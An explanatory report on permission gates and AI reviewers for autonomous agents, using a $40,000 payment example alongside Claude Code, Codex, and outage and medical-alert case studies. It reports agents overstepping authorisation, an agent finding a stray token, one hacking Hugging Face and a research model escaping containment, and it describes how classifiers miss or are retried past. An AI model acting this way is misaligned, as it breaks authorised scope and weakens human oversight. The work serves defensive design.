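The classifier checks an action against more than twenty rules on what to block, then against a short list of exceptions, and then against what the user authorised. It is supposed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

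Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier because they could persuade it to allow a bad action. An agent might write that "the user implicitly approved it earlier". Anthropic also withholds the results of tool calls, since web pages and files can contain hostile instructions. The classifier did worse on a set of unauthorised actions when Anthropic included both kinds of text. When the classifier received only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

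Withholding tool results from the classifier makes some of the agent's errors harder to detect. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the classifier cannot distinguish an ID the agent found in a list of the user's jobs from one it made up.

Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions. In the "overeager" cases, the agent was trying to help but went further than the user had authorised.

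| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only actions that the first has flagged. It can release legitimate actions, but it may also release overeager ones, and it cannot catch anything the first stage missed. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them overeager. At Anthropic's rates, the first stage alone would block about 850 legitimate actions and miss fewer than one overeager action. Both stages together would block about 40 legitimate actions and miss nearly two overeager ones. Whether avoiding about 800 false blocks justifies roughly one more miss depends on the harm that miss would do. It would be justified if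 the agent deleted a scratch file, but not if it sent $40,000 to a stranger.

The 17% comes from about nine misses among 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This suggests that the changes also work on attacks Anthropic had not studied, although the test does not measure the miss rate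 in ordinary use.

### Mistaking a related approval for consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. In one example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to a program, and the agent decides to force-push, which can overwrite the project's history. The user's request doesn't mention overwriting anything. In other cases, the classifier treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one later.

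A payment agent could fail in the same way. If the finance manager writes "please deal with the overdue invoices", the message is evidence that the manager wants suppliers to be paid, but not consent to send $40,000 to an account number that the agent inferred from an old invoice. Yesterday's approval of $4,000 for the same supplier doesn't cover the payment. A reviewer has to check whether the manager's words cover this amount and this recipient, and may assume they do because the message is about overdue invoices.

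Anthropic tried to correct the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm, because people rarely spell out everything they permit. If the classifier required explicit consent for every detail, it would block much of the work that users expect the agent to do.

Approval fatigue makes past approvals even less reliable as evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If a clerk approves 50 payments without reading them, an AI reviewer that treats this as a pattern of consent will base its own decisions on approvals that don't show what the clerk wanted.

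The user's message strongly influences the classifier's verdicts. To record auto mode's verdicts on particular tool calls, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, needed an agent to propose those calls. When they put the instruction to make a call in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. They got usable verdicts only after moving the instruction to the system prompt, where developers put an agent's standing instructions. Giving weight to the user's message is reasonable, since a user who asks for a transfer has normally authorised it. But the classifier presumably gives the same weight to instructions that a user pastes in without reading.

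Codex has a narrower form of consent for actions that its reviewer has denied. According to OpenAI, a user can approve one retry of the exact action. The approval does not extend to similar actions, and the retry still goes through review.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Few of Codex's actions leave its restricted area, or *sandbox*, so few need a review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied 7.

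Auto-review receives more information than Claude Code's classifier. It can read tool results and the agent's messages to the user, though not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing facts without changing anything. It could therefore check where the job number abc123 came from. However, it also reads text that an attacker or the agent may have written to mislead it.

OpenAI reports *recall*, the share of unsafe cases that the reviewer stops. The figures come from April 2026, when Auto-review ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking.

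| Test | Recall |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads) | 99.3% |
| Hard version of MonitoringBench | 96.1% |

The prompt injection figure covers only attacks that run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. With deletions and data tampering included, recall falls to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that Auto-review allowed most of these extra cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed. In MonitoringBench, the reviewer gets credit for catching a whole series of actions if it would reject any one of them, even if some of the harm is done by then.

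Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on synthetic cases because dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own traffic. It missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions, while Claude Code's classifier missed 17% of a small set of real ones. These rates don't show that Auto-review is better, because one comes from synthetic actions and the other from real ones.

The evidence on false blocks has a different problem. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. But if people approve requests without reading them, their approval does not show that the requests were safe, and some could have been bad actions that both the user and Auto-review let through.

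Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare its auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review by running 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without a reviewer, 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models' resistance therefore depended little on auto mode's classifier, while Auto-review prevented about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

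### What outside researchers found

Independent tests have produced much higher miss rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 requests that deliberately left the limits of the task unclear. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond those limits. One reason was that 36.8% of actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which skip the classifier. Even among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

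*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 128 requests in November with newer versions of three programming agents.

| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

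None of the three reviewers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a request to delete old files from some experiments did not mention that only the user's own files could be deleted. The miss rates therefore measure how reviewers behave when nobody has told them the limits, and the classifier's 54% should not be taken as its miss rate in ordinary use.

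Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and part of the software the permission covered. On the same recorded actions, miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. False blocks fell too, from 42% to 2% for Claude Code. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with these limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions.

A stronger model did not make up for the missing sentence. With a stronger reviewer, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the new model refused all second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

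Codex's reviewer, which rates both authorisation and risk, sometimes approved actions even after it had identified them as unauthorised. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them. Its written reasons usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible, but the same reasoning would allow a small enough payment without anyone's permission.

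The test by Sharma and colleagues included banking tasks, which are closer to paying invoices. They offered auto mode tool calls that a task did not need and weighted each by the harm it could do. Auto mode allowed 30% of this unnecessary access, while four research systems allowed between 8% and 13%. Restricting the agent to the tools required for each task would have allowed 36%. The comparison is not exact, because Sharma and colleagues could score auto mode only on the calls that its agent agreed to propose. Auto mode also refused fewer legitimate calls, at most 8 of 316, while each of the other systems refused at least 17.

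AI reviewers can be very accurate when they are given the evidence of permission. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on the same actions with valid and invalid permission, such as a refund before and after someone had withdrawn the right to issue it. Two of the systems judged all 160 cases correctly. Another, Nemotron, allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden actions. In a separate test on 1,215 access requests, a second AI reviewer added to a strong first one prevented only one wrong approval and rejected 171 valid requests.

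An AI reviewer can check hundreds of actions against a stated permission without getting tired, but somebody has to state the permission. Yan's experiment shows that it is hard to get users to do this. A third group of participants could set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that the assistant asked about.

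It may be better to take the limits from a plan, since users evidently read plans closely enough to reject 39% of them. For the payment agent, the plan could be an approved list of suppliers and maximum amounts. Such a list may achieve smaller reductions than Yang and colleagues measured, because they wrote their statements of scope from the benchmark's answer key. They did not test what happens when the person stating the limits leaves one out.

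## What should happen after an action is stopped?

Suppose the gate holds the $40,000 payment because the agent inferred the supplier's account number. The money is safe, but the invoice is still due, and the agent has other suppliers to pay. The company has to decide how much of the agent's work to stop, where to hold the payment, who can verify the account number and how long they have.

The *scope* of a stop can be one action, one task, one agent or every agent. A doubtful account number affects one payment, so the gate can hold that payment and let the agent carry on with the other invoices. If the agent reacts by splitting the payment into five smaller ones, the company has a reason to stop the agent. If the approval server fails, the gate cannot check any agent's payments and has to hold them all.

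In July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused every frontier-model run in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined the jobs one by one to decide which could resume. A broad stop like this is quick to order because working out which jobs are affected can wait until later, but it has to be done before they restart.

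The held payment needs to be stored outside the agent, because the agent's session may end before anyone answers. The conversation is an unreliable place to store it. Anthropic warns that when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, a limit the user stated earlier can be lost along with the message that contained it. A separate queue can keep the exact tool call, the invoice and the reason for the stop. When someone releases the payment, the gate should run all its checks again, because the manager's approval may have expired by then.

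How to resolve a stopped action depends on which fact is missing. Here, a clerk has to call the supplier at a number the company already has, because a forged invoice would list the forger's number.

If the invoice is due in ten days, the clerk might get two days to reach the supplier before the case passes to the finance manager, with the payment still on hold. In August 2026, OpenAI described a time limit for alerts about its research jobs. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages three teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The job can keep running during those 30 minutes, so the alert is only a warning at first.

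### Fernandez's recovery loop

In Fernandez's model, a HALT starts a *recovery loop*:

1. The system identifies the smallest set of unresolved facts, in this case the account number.
2. A monitoring layer directs the search towards them.
3. The system obtains the facts or reduces the scope of the action. If neither works, it may return to its last consistent state.
4. It evaluates the authority again.
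5. If it reaches an answer, it leaves the halt. Otherwise, it stays halted or escalates the case.

The agent could reduce the scope by drafting the transfer without sending it. Fernandez has a separate code for this, which applies when authority is "partially constructible". That fits awkwardly with his definition, under which authority is either constructible or not. It is simpler to treat the draft as a different action that requires establishing fewer facts.

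Fernandez proves that a halt will eventually end in EXECUTE or DENY under three conditions. The missing facts must become observable in finite time, the checks must finish in finite time, and the facts must stay settled long enough for the system to evaluate them. This does not guarantee that the stopped action will resume. If the supplier has changed banks, the loop ends in DENY and the agent has to propose a new payment.

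Even this weaker promise follows almost directly from the definitions, since EXECUTE and DENY are the only outcomes left once the facts are available. The hard part is obtaining those facts, for instance by reaching the supplier, and the proof assumes this has been done.

Fernandez's sample code waits for an update and then starts again. It has no timeout, no count of attempts and no step that contacts a person, so it can wait forever if the supplier has gone out of business. Fernandez acknowledges that a system with unreliable data may stay halted indefinitely, and warns that rapidly changing facts could make it alternate between halting and executing.

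A company can set a time limit on stopped actions without weakening the proof that nothing runs unchecked, as long as any action that reaches the limit is refused or sent to a person. For example, the queue could mark a stopped payment as unresolved after two days and assign it to the finance manager. The company can test this rule, unlike a promise that the payment will "eventually" resume.

### Deny and continue

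When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, it usually lets the agent decide what to do next. The agent receives the denial as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. Anthropic calls this *deny and continue*. Codex gives its agent a similar instruction.

Deny and continue makes false blocks less disruptive, because the agent usually needs only one more attempt. If every false block ended the session instead, and the classifier made such errors independently at its measured rate of 0.4%, a session of 200 calls would have about a 55% chance of ending by mistake.

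An agent that is always allowed to try again can keep pushing for something it should not do. Claude Code and Codex therefore limit repeated denials. The limit is three in a row or 20 in total in Claude Code, and three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews in Codex.

The two longer limits affect a persistent agent differently. In Codex, an agent can continue indefinitely if nine of every 50 requests are denied, as long as it never has three denials in a row. Claude Code counts denials over the whole session, so the same agent would reach the limit of 20 after about 110 reviews. An honest agent is unlikely to reach that limit, since at a false-block rate of 0.4% it would take about 5,000 calls.

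The limits also restrict how many versions of a forbidden action the agent can try. Anthropic's classifier misses 17% of overeager actions. If it judged every attempt independently, an agent would get at least one of three attempts through 43% of the time, and at least one of 20 attempts through 98% of the time. The real figures are probably lower, because a classifier that has rejected one version is likely to reject a similar one, but each extra attempt still gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake.

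### When nobody is present

Developers often run agents overnight or in automated processes, with nobody there to answer a prompt. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit on denials. By November, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code instead refused the action and the agent kept working.

If the payment agent starts at 2 a.m. and the run ends after three denials, suppliers whose invoices are further down the list go unpaid. If the run continues, those suppliers are paid, but an agent that has just had three requests denied keeps its access until morning, and the limit no longer restricts how often it can try. A company could compromise by letting the agent continue with narrower permissions, such as reading invoices and preparing drafts, while its payments wait in the queue.

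Claude Code also has a mode called dontAsk for unattended work. It denies any action that would normally prompt the user, so the agent never waits for an answer. This suits a task whose permissions someone can list beforehand. If confirming an account number isn't on the list, the payment fails every night until a person reads the log.

### Sapien sends denials to the agent

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a gate that returns every denial to the agent rather than the user. They argue that asking the user would shift the burden of enforcement onto a person.

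Before the agent starts, a language model turns the user's request into a policy. The model receives only the request and the tools' documentation, so a malicious invoice cannot influence the policy. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to read the list of invoices before paying, fixes Acme as the recipient and allows only the amount on the invoice. If a call breaks the policy, the agent receives the detail that failed and the source code of the check. Claude Code usually gives its agent only the name of the rule.

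Such detailed feedback could help a hijacked agent look for a way around the controls. Tiffany and colleagues accounted for this by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent. Sapien's policies still ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo, a set of 97 mostly short tasks, and 62–85% on Toolathlon, a set of 108 longer ones.

How well agents recovered from a denial depended on the task. In the full Toolathlon test, Sapien blocked 233 actions, and the agent resolved 84% of these blocks within one retry. On AgentDojo, Sapien blocked 54 actions in 388 runs. An allowed call followed only 17 of those blocks, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a denial failed. Most of the AgentDojo blocks fell on the action that would have completed the task, such as changing the amount of a scheduled payment. In those cases the agent had no other way to complete the task, so it repeated the call or gave up.

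The $40,000 payment resembles the AgentDojo cases. An agent that can't download a file in one way may find another, but the payment has to go to the supplier's correct account. Deny-and-continue therefore seems better suited to programming than to payments, where a person often has to supply the missing fact.

A person can also help when the check itself is wrong. One of Sapien's checks rejected an update to a rent "standing order" because the bank's records stored it as a one-time payment. The user could have cleared this up in seconds, but Sapien doesn't prompt the user. Tiffany and colleagues suggest adding a confirmation step after Sapien for high-stakes actions. That step would cover only actions Sapien had already allowed, so it could stop one allowed by mistake but couldn't restore a payment that Sapien had wrongly blocked.

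Sapien also does not guarantee that the task gets done. Instructions hidden in an invoice could cause the agent to stop working without making a forbidden call. The supplier would then go unpaid, and the log would contain no denial to explain why.

### Stopping between two linked steps

To settle an invoice, the agent has to send the money and mark the invoice as paid. Suppose it marks the invoice first and the gate then holds the transfer. The supplier hasn't been paid, but the invoice is no longer on the list of unpaid bills, so nobody at the company will follow up. If the gate had stopped the agent before either step, the invoice would still be on the list.

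If the agent instead sends the money first and a halt stops it before it updates the list, the invoice still looks unpaid, and the agent may pay it again on its next run.

Fernandez's model joins the check and the action into one indivisible unit, so the facts cannot change between them. This protects each step, but one step can still happen without the other. A database can guarantee that two changes happen together or not at all, but the company's database does not control the bank. The gate can reduce the risk by checking both steps before it allows the first. The agent can also mark the invoice "payment pending", which remains accurate if the transfer is stopped.

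For longer tasks, the system can save *checkpoints*, which are records of the work at known points. An agent that stops after 60 of 100 invoices can then resume at the 61st. But a checkpoint restores only what the system saved. If the company returns the agent to a checkpoint from before a payment, the agent's records won't show the payment, even though the bank has sent the money. Before the agent resumes, a person or program has to compare its records with the bank's.

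Fernandez's option of returning to the last consistent state has the same limit. It can restore the company's own records, but reversing other effects takes a new action, such as asking the bank to return the money. Some steps, such as sending a confidential file, cannot really be reversed, so it is safer to leave them until everything else has succeeded.

Reversing an action can also cause damage. Programmers use the command "git reset --hard" to return a project to an earlier version, but it also discards changes not yet saved to the project's history. Claude Code's classifier blocks this command by default. Before the classifier runs, Claude Code checks whether the project contains unsaved work and passes it the result.

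A halt can also prevent clean-up. If the company stops the payment agent completely, the agent cannot remove a false "paid" mark, so a person or a separate program needs permission to remove it.

### Overrides and emergency access

An *override* lets a person release an action that the gate has stopped. Codex allows a single retry of a denied action, which the user selects from a list of up to ten recent denials. According to OpenAI, the AI reviewer receives the user's approval but can deny the action again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

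Claude Code also lets users approve a blocked action in conversation, but the approval has to be specific. "You can force-push" does not clear a block on overwriting a project's history, because the user has not named the branch. An approval normally covers one action. Some blocks remain whatever the user writes, and to run an action that is still blocked, the user has to leave auto mode and answer an ordinary permission prompt.

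A similar override for the invoice would name the supplier, the amount and the full account number, and would expire after one payment. It could supply the finance manager's authority, but it would not verify the account number. If the manager releases the money without calling the supplier, the log should record that the manager accepted the risk, so that nobody later mistakes the override for confirmation of the number.

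*Emergency access* is a separate route for cases where the normal checks have failed and waiting would do harm. Suppose the approval server is down and an electricity bill is due today. Two named managers could have access that lets them pay that bill and expires within the hour. The system would immediately alert a third person and keep a log that the managers cannot alter, and someone else would review the payment the next day.

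The emergency route must work without the broken server, and the agent must not be able to use that route. The PocketOS agent found its token in an unrelated file, so emergency credentials stored anywhere an agent can read give it a way around the gate. Claude Code's bypassPermissions mode is much broader than this kind of emergency access. It removes permission prompts and safety checks from almost every action, although explicit deny rules still apply.

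### How quickly a halt order takes effect

An order to stop a whole agent takes time to reach it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November 2026, that tracks the company's research jobs. The system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. A monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses. The stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the permission check uses a cache, and OpenAI is working to make it immediate. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that Control Room covers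 until the service returns.

The refusal comes at the next request for output, so a command the agent has already sent to another system may still finish. Even an immediate order would have been too late for PocketOS, which lost its database to a single request.

OpenAI's 35 seconds are counted from when someone, or an automatic monitor, decides to stop the job. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* describes a case from 20 September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room. A research model found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, more than 250 times the delay OpenAI now reports, until someone stopped it manually. A company that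 wants to know how fast it can stop an agent should therefore time a full drill, from the first alert to the agent's last action.

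## When does stopping cause harm?

Holding a supplier's payment for a few days usually does little damage. Stopping can do much more damage when one broken check halts thousands of unrelated actions, or when the stopped system blocks a road or keeps a drug from a patient.

### Google's blank fields

On 12 June 2025, a policy record with blank fields disrupted Google's cloud services around the world. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report, which traces the fault to Service Control. This program checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's usage limit, or *quota*.

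Google had added a quota check on 29 May and released it one region at a time, but no policy then in use triggered the new code, so the release did not test it. On 12 June, at about 10:45 Pacific time, a policy change introduced the blank fields, and Google's databases copied them to every region within seconds. Service Control had no code for handling the error, so it crashed, restarted, and crashed again.

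Google's engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40 minutes. In some of the larger regions, so many copies of Service Control then restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read from, and one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google took about an hour to post its first notice because the outage had also taken down its status page. Ventrata told its customers that some checkout orders and payments might not be going through.

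Google's Service Control failed closed because it had crashed and couldn't approve requests, not because anyone had decided that a blank field should block them. A setting like Kubernetes' "Ignore" helps only if another program is still running to apply it.

Google promised to divide Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that it can still serve requests when one check fails. This is easy to justify for quotas, since a customer who exceeds one for an hour uses some extra capacity. Failing open on authorisation could give a stranger access to a customer's data, and Google did not specify which checks the promise covers. A payment gate should also treat usage limits and authorisation differently. The company can probably let the $40,000 payment continue if the check on the agent's daily number of requests breaks, but it should hold the money if the check on the finance manager's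 approval breaks.

AI models can also depend on a shared check. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026, a configuration change disrupted a safety filter that supports all of Google's Gemini models, and error rates rose for almost two hours. Customers received errors that indicated an overload, so an agent would have had no reason to suspect the filter and might have made the overload worse by retrying.

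### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. One of its products scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot, and websites use the scores to decide which visitors to block. The scoring model reads a file of *features*, the traits it uses to recognise bots, which Cloudflare regenerates every five minutes.

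That morning, a change to a database's permissions filled the file with duplicate entries. The software normally used about 60 features and allowed up to 200. When a file exceeded that limit, the software crashed and visitors saw error pages, according to Cloudflare (2025). The first errors appeared at 11:28 UTC. Engineers replaced the file with an earlier version, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

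Some customers were still on an older version of Cloudflare's software, which did not crash but gave every request a score of zero. Websites with rules against bots therefore blocked large numbers of real people. The software had not determined whether the requests came from bots, but the websites treated the zero as if it had, much as Citigroup's trader trusted a total based on a price of −1.

In the same outage, failing closed worked well for Cloudflare Access, which checks people's identities before they can open a company's internal applications. Most people who tried to log in during the first hour and a half got an error page, but none of the failed logins reached an application, and people who had already logged in could keep working. An hour without bot detection is probably better than an hour offline for a shop's home page, but a payroll system should stay closed if it can't identify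 its users.

### Waymo's cars at dark traffic lights

A stopped vehicle is not always safe. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a traffic light with no power as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a taxi also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025).

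On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and for the first few hours they had no notable difficulty. At about 5 p.m., the vehicles' requests to remote staff for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and the staff fell behind. Some vehicles waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. and told the fleet to pull over and park.

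Waymo (2026) later told its California regulator that 829 vehicles in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo notes that not all of these stops were at dark signals, since ordinary traffic also causes long stops. In more than 96% of cases the vehicle eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three of the stopped vehicles got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and waited on hold for 53 minutes during at least one call, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, pointed out that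 the robotaxis also blocked one another, so clearing one might have required moving another first.

The remote staff could usually answer promptly because vehicles sent questions at different times. The power cut made many vehicles send the same question at once. A company could face the same problem if it has only enough reviewers for an average day and a check that many agents share fails. Suppose a clerk can answer 30 questions an hour and the agents normally send 10. If the supplier register fails and the agents start sending 60 an hour, there will be 60 unanswered questions after two hours, and a new one will wait two hours before the clerk reaches it.

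This weakens the case against stopping, because the harm came partly from a shortage of people to answer. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". Waymo could also have chosen a better place to stop, since a car at an intersection is in the way within seconds, while a parked car can wait for hours.

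Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which lets vehicles there cross dark intersections without contacting remote staff, a Waymo manager said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This shortens the queue by removing a check, so nobody outside the car would catch a mistake there.

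Waymo's vehicles have features that keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, but these features have made some vehicles move when they should have stayed stopped. After a software update in August 2025, some vehicles stopped for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out, because the software calculated that they might be obstructing it. Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The corrected software prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over clearing the way.

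Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026, partly because some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Police directed traffic by hand during the blackout, so a car that crosses dark intersections without requesting confirmation has to recognise an officer directing traffic there. The recall doesn't show that the blackout changes were a mistake.

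### A drug combination that some patients needed

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can strengthen its effect enough to cause dangerous bleeding. Hospital ordering systems warn about such combinations, but clinicians override many of the warnings. Brian Strom and colleagues tested a stronger control in a randomised trial published in 2010 and summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016).

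The trial began in August 2006 and assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia to two groups. In one group, the computer blocked orders that would have combined the drugs. Strom and colleagues called this a "nearly" hard stop, which takes extra steps to get past, usually a call to the pharmacy. In the other group, a pharmacist called the clinician to express concern, as was the usual practice, according to the medical blogger doctorrw (2010), in *The CPOE patient safety dogma is gradually coming apart at the seams*.

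Strom and colleagues counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded successfully to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the stop and 20 of 148 (13.5%) without it. After statistical adjustment, the odds of a reorder with the stop were about an eighth of the odds without it (odds ratio 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33).

The university's review board ended the trial early, after six months. Four patients in the hard-stop group had not received one of the drugs when they needed it. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reports that the delays harmed none of the four, but Strom said the stop "actually hurt people", according to Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?*.

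At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have succeeded without the stop, so the stop produced about 85 additional successes, or roughly 21 for each of the four delayed treatments. But success here means that clinicians did not repeat an order, and the figures don't show how many of those orders would have led to bleeding. If few would have, preventing them may not have justified the four delays.

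This stop could already be overridden, and four patients still waited too long. A defender of hard stops could reply that the rule needed a better exception for patients who need both drugs immediately, but that exception might also take too long to use. A company that allows overrides at its own gate should therefore measure how long an override takes, including at night.

A company can learn little about its agents from the trial's percentages. Clinicians learn to ignore alerts after seeing too many, and they may reorder a drug because they know something about the patient that isn't in the computer. An agent usually has only the information in its messages, files and tools, and it may also look for a way around a block.

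The evidence on alerts is weak even for clinicians. The systematic review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that most studies did not meet its quality criteria. Only 2 of 13 randomised trials concealed which group the next participant would join, and 12 of 56 before-and-after studies accounted for seasonal changes.

The reason for the delays does carry over to software. A rule can be right for almost every case and wrong for a few, and the gate may lack the information to tell them apart. If the company's gate holds all payments to new accounts, it will stop many payments on forged invoices, but it will also stop an urgent payment to a plumber the company has never used, needed to fix a leaking ceiling. A clinician can see that a patient is waiting, but nobody may notice that an agent's payment is stuck until the plumber refuses to come.

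### Forcing a halt on purpose

None of these failures began with an attack, but an attacker could try to cause similar ones. A *denial-of-service* attack makes a system unusable, often by overwhelming it with traffic. A gate that fails closed gives attackers another way to do this, because breaking the check stops all the work behind it. A company may not know for some time whether a halt is an accident. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack when their network kept failing and recovering.

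Google's faulty record came from inside the company, but a payment gate also has to process documents from strangers. If one malformed invoice can crash the checker, whoever sends it can stop every other payment. Checking each document in a separate process means that a crash holds up only that document.

An attacker could also overwhelm the reviewers. A clerk who checks 30 invoices an hour would need 20 hours to clear 600 fake ones, each with a slightly wrong account number, and real suppliers would wait in the same queue. The company could limit how many unresolved invoices each sender may have, but an attacker who can impersonate a supplier could use up that supplier's limit and block its real invoices.

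Failing open would prevent these halts, but an attacker who wants to steal money could then break the check on purpose, which was Langley's objection to soft-fail in browsers. If the gate fails closed, the attacker may instead cause a halt, hoping that staff will switch the gate off. After a morning of unpaid bills, a manager might order engineers to release everything in the queue, including a forged $40,000 invoice. The company should decide beforehand who can give that order and which payments the order may never release.

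### Using the last rules that worked

After its outages, Cloudflare reviewed how its critical products behave when something breaks. If its software cannot read a new configuration, it now keeps using the last one that worked wherever possible. Cloudflare calls this "fail stale". If no earlier version is available, its teams have decided case by case whether to fail open or closed, and bot detection fails open. If Cloudflare's software had failed stale in November 2025, websites would have stayed online with slightly outdated bot detection.

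A payment gate could do the same when its rule file won't load. It could apply yesterday's rules, which require approval above $10,000, so the agent could still pay small invoices while an engineer repairs the file. But the old rules may allow payments the company has since prohibited. If the company removed a fraudulent supplier from its approved list this morning and the new list won't load, the agent could still pay that supplier.

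The company could reduce this risk by letting the old rules expire after a few hours and by sending the gate a separate update whenever someone is removed, so that a broken supplier list doesn't block that update. Falling back to old rules also works only if the gate can detect that the new ones are bad. If someone types $100,000 instead of $10,000, the file loads normally and replaces the correct version.

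### Releasing rules in stages

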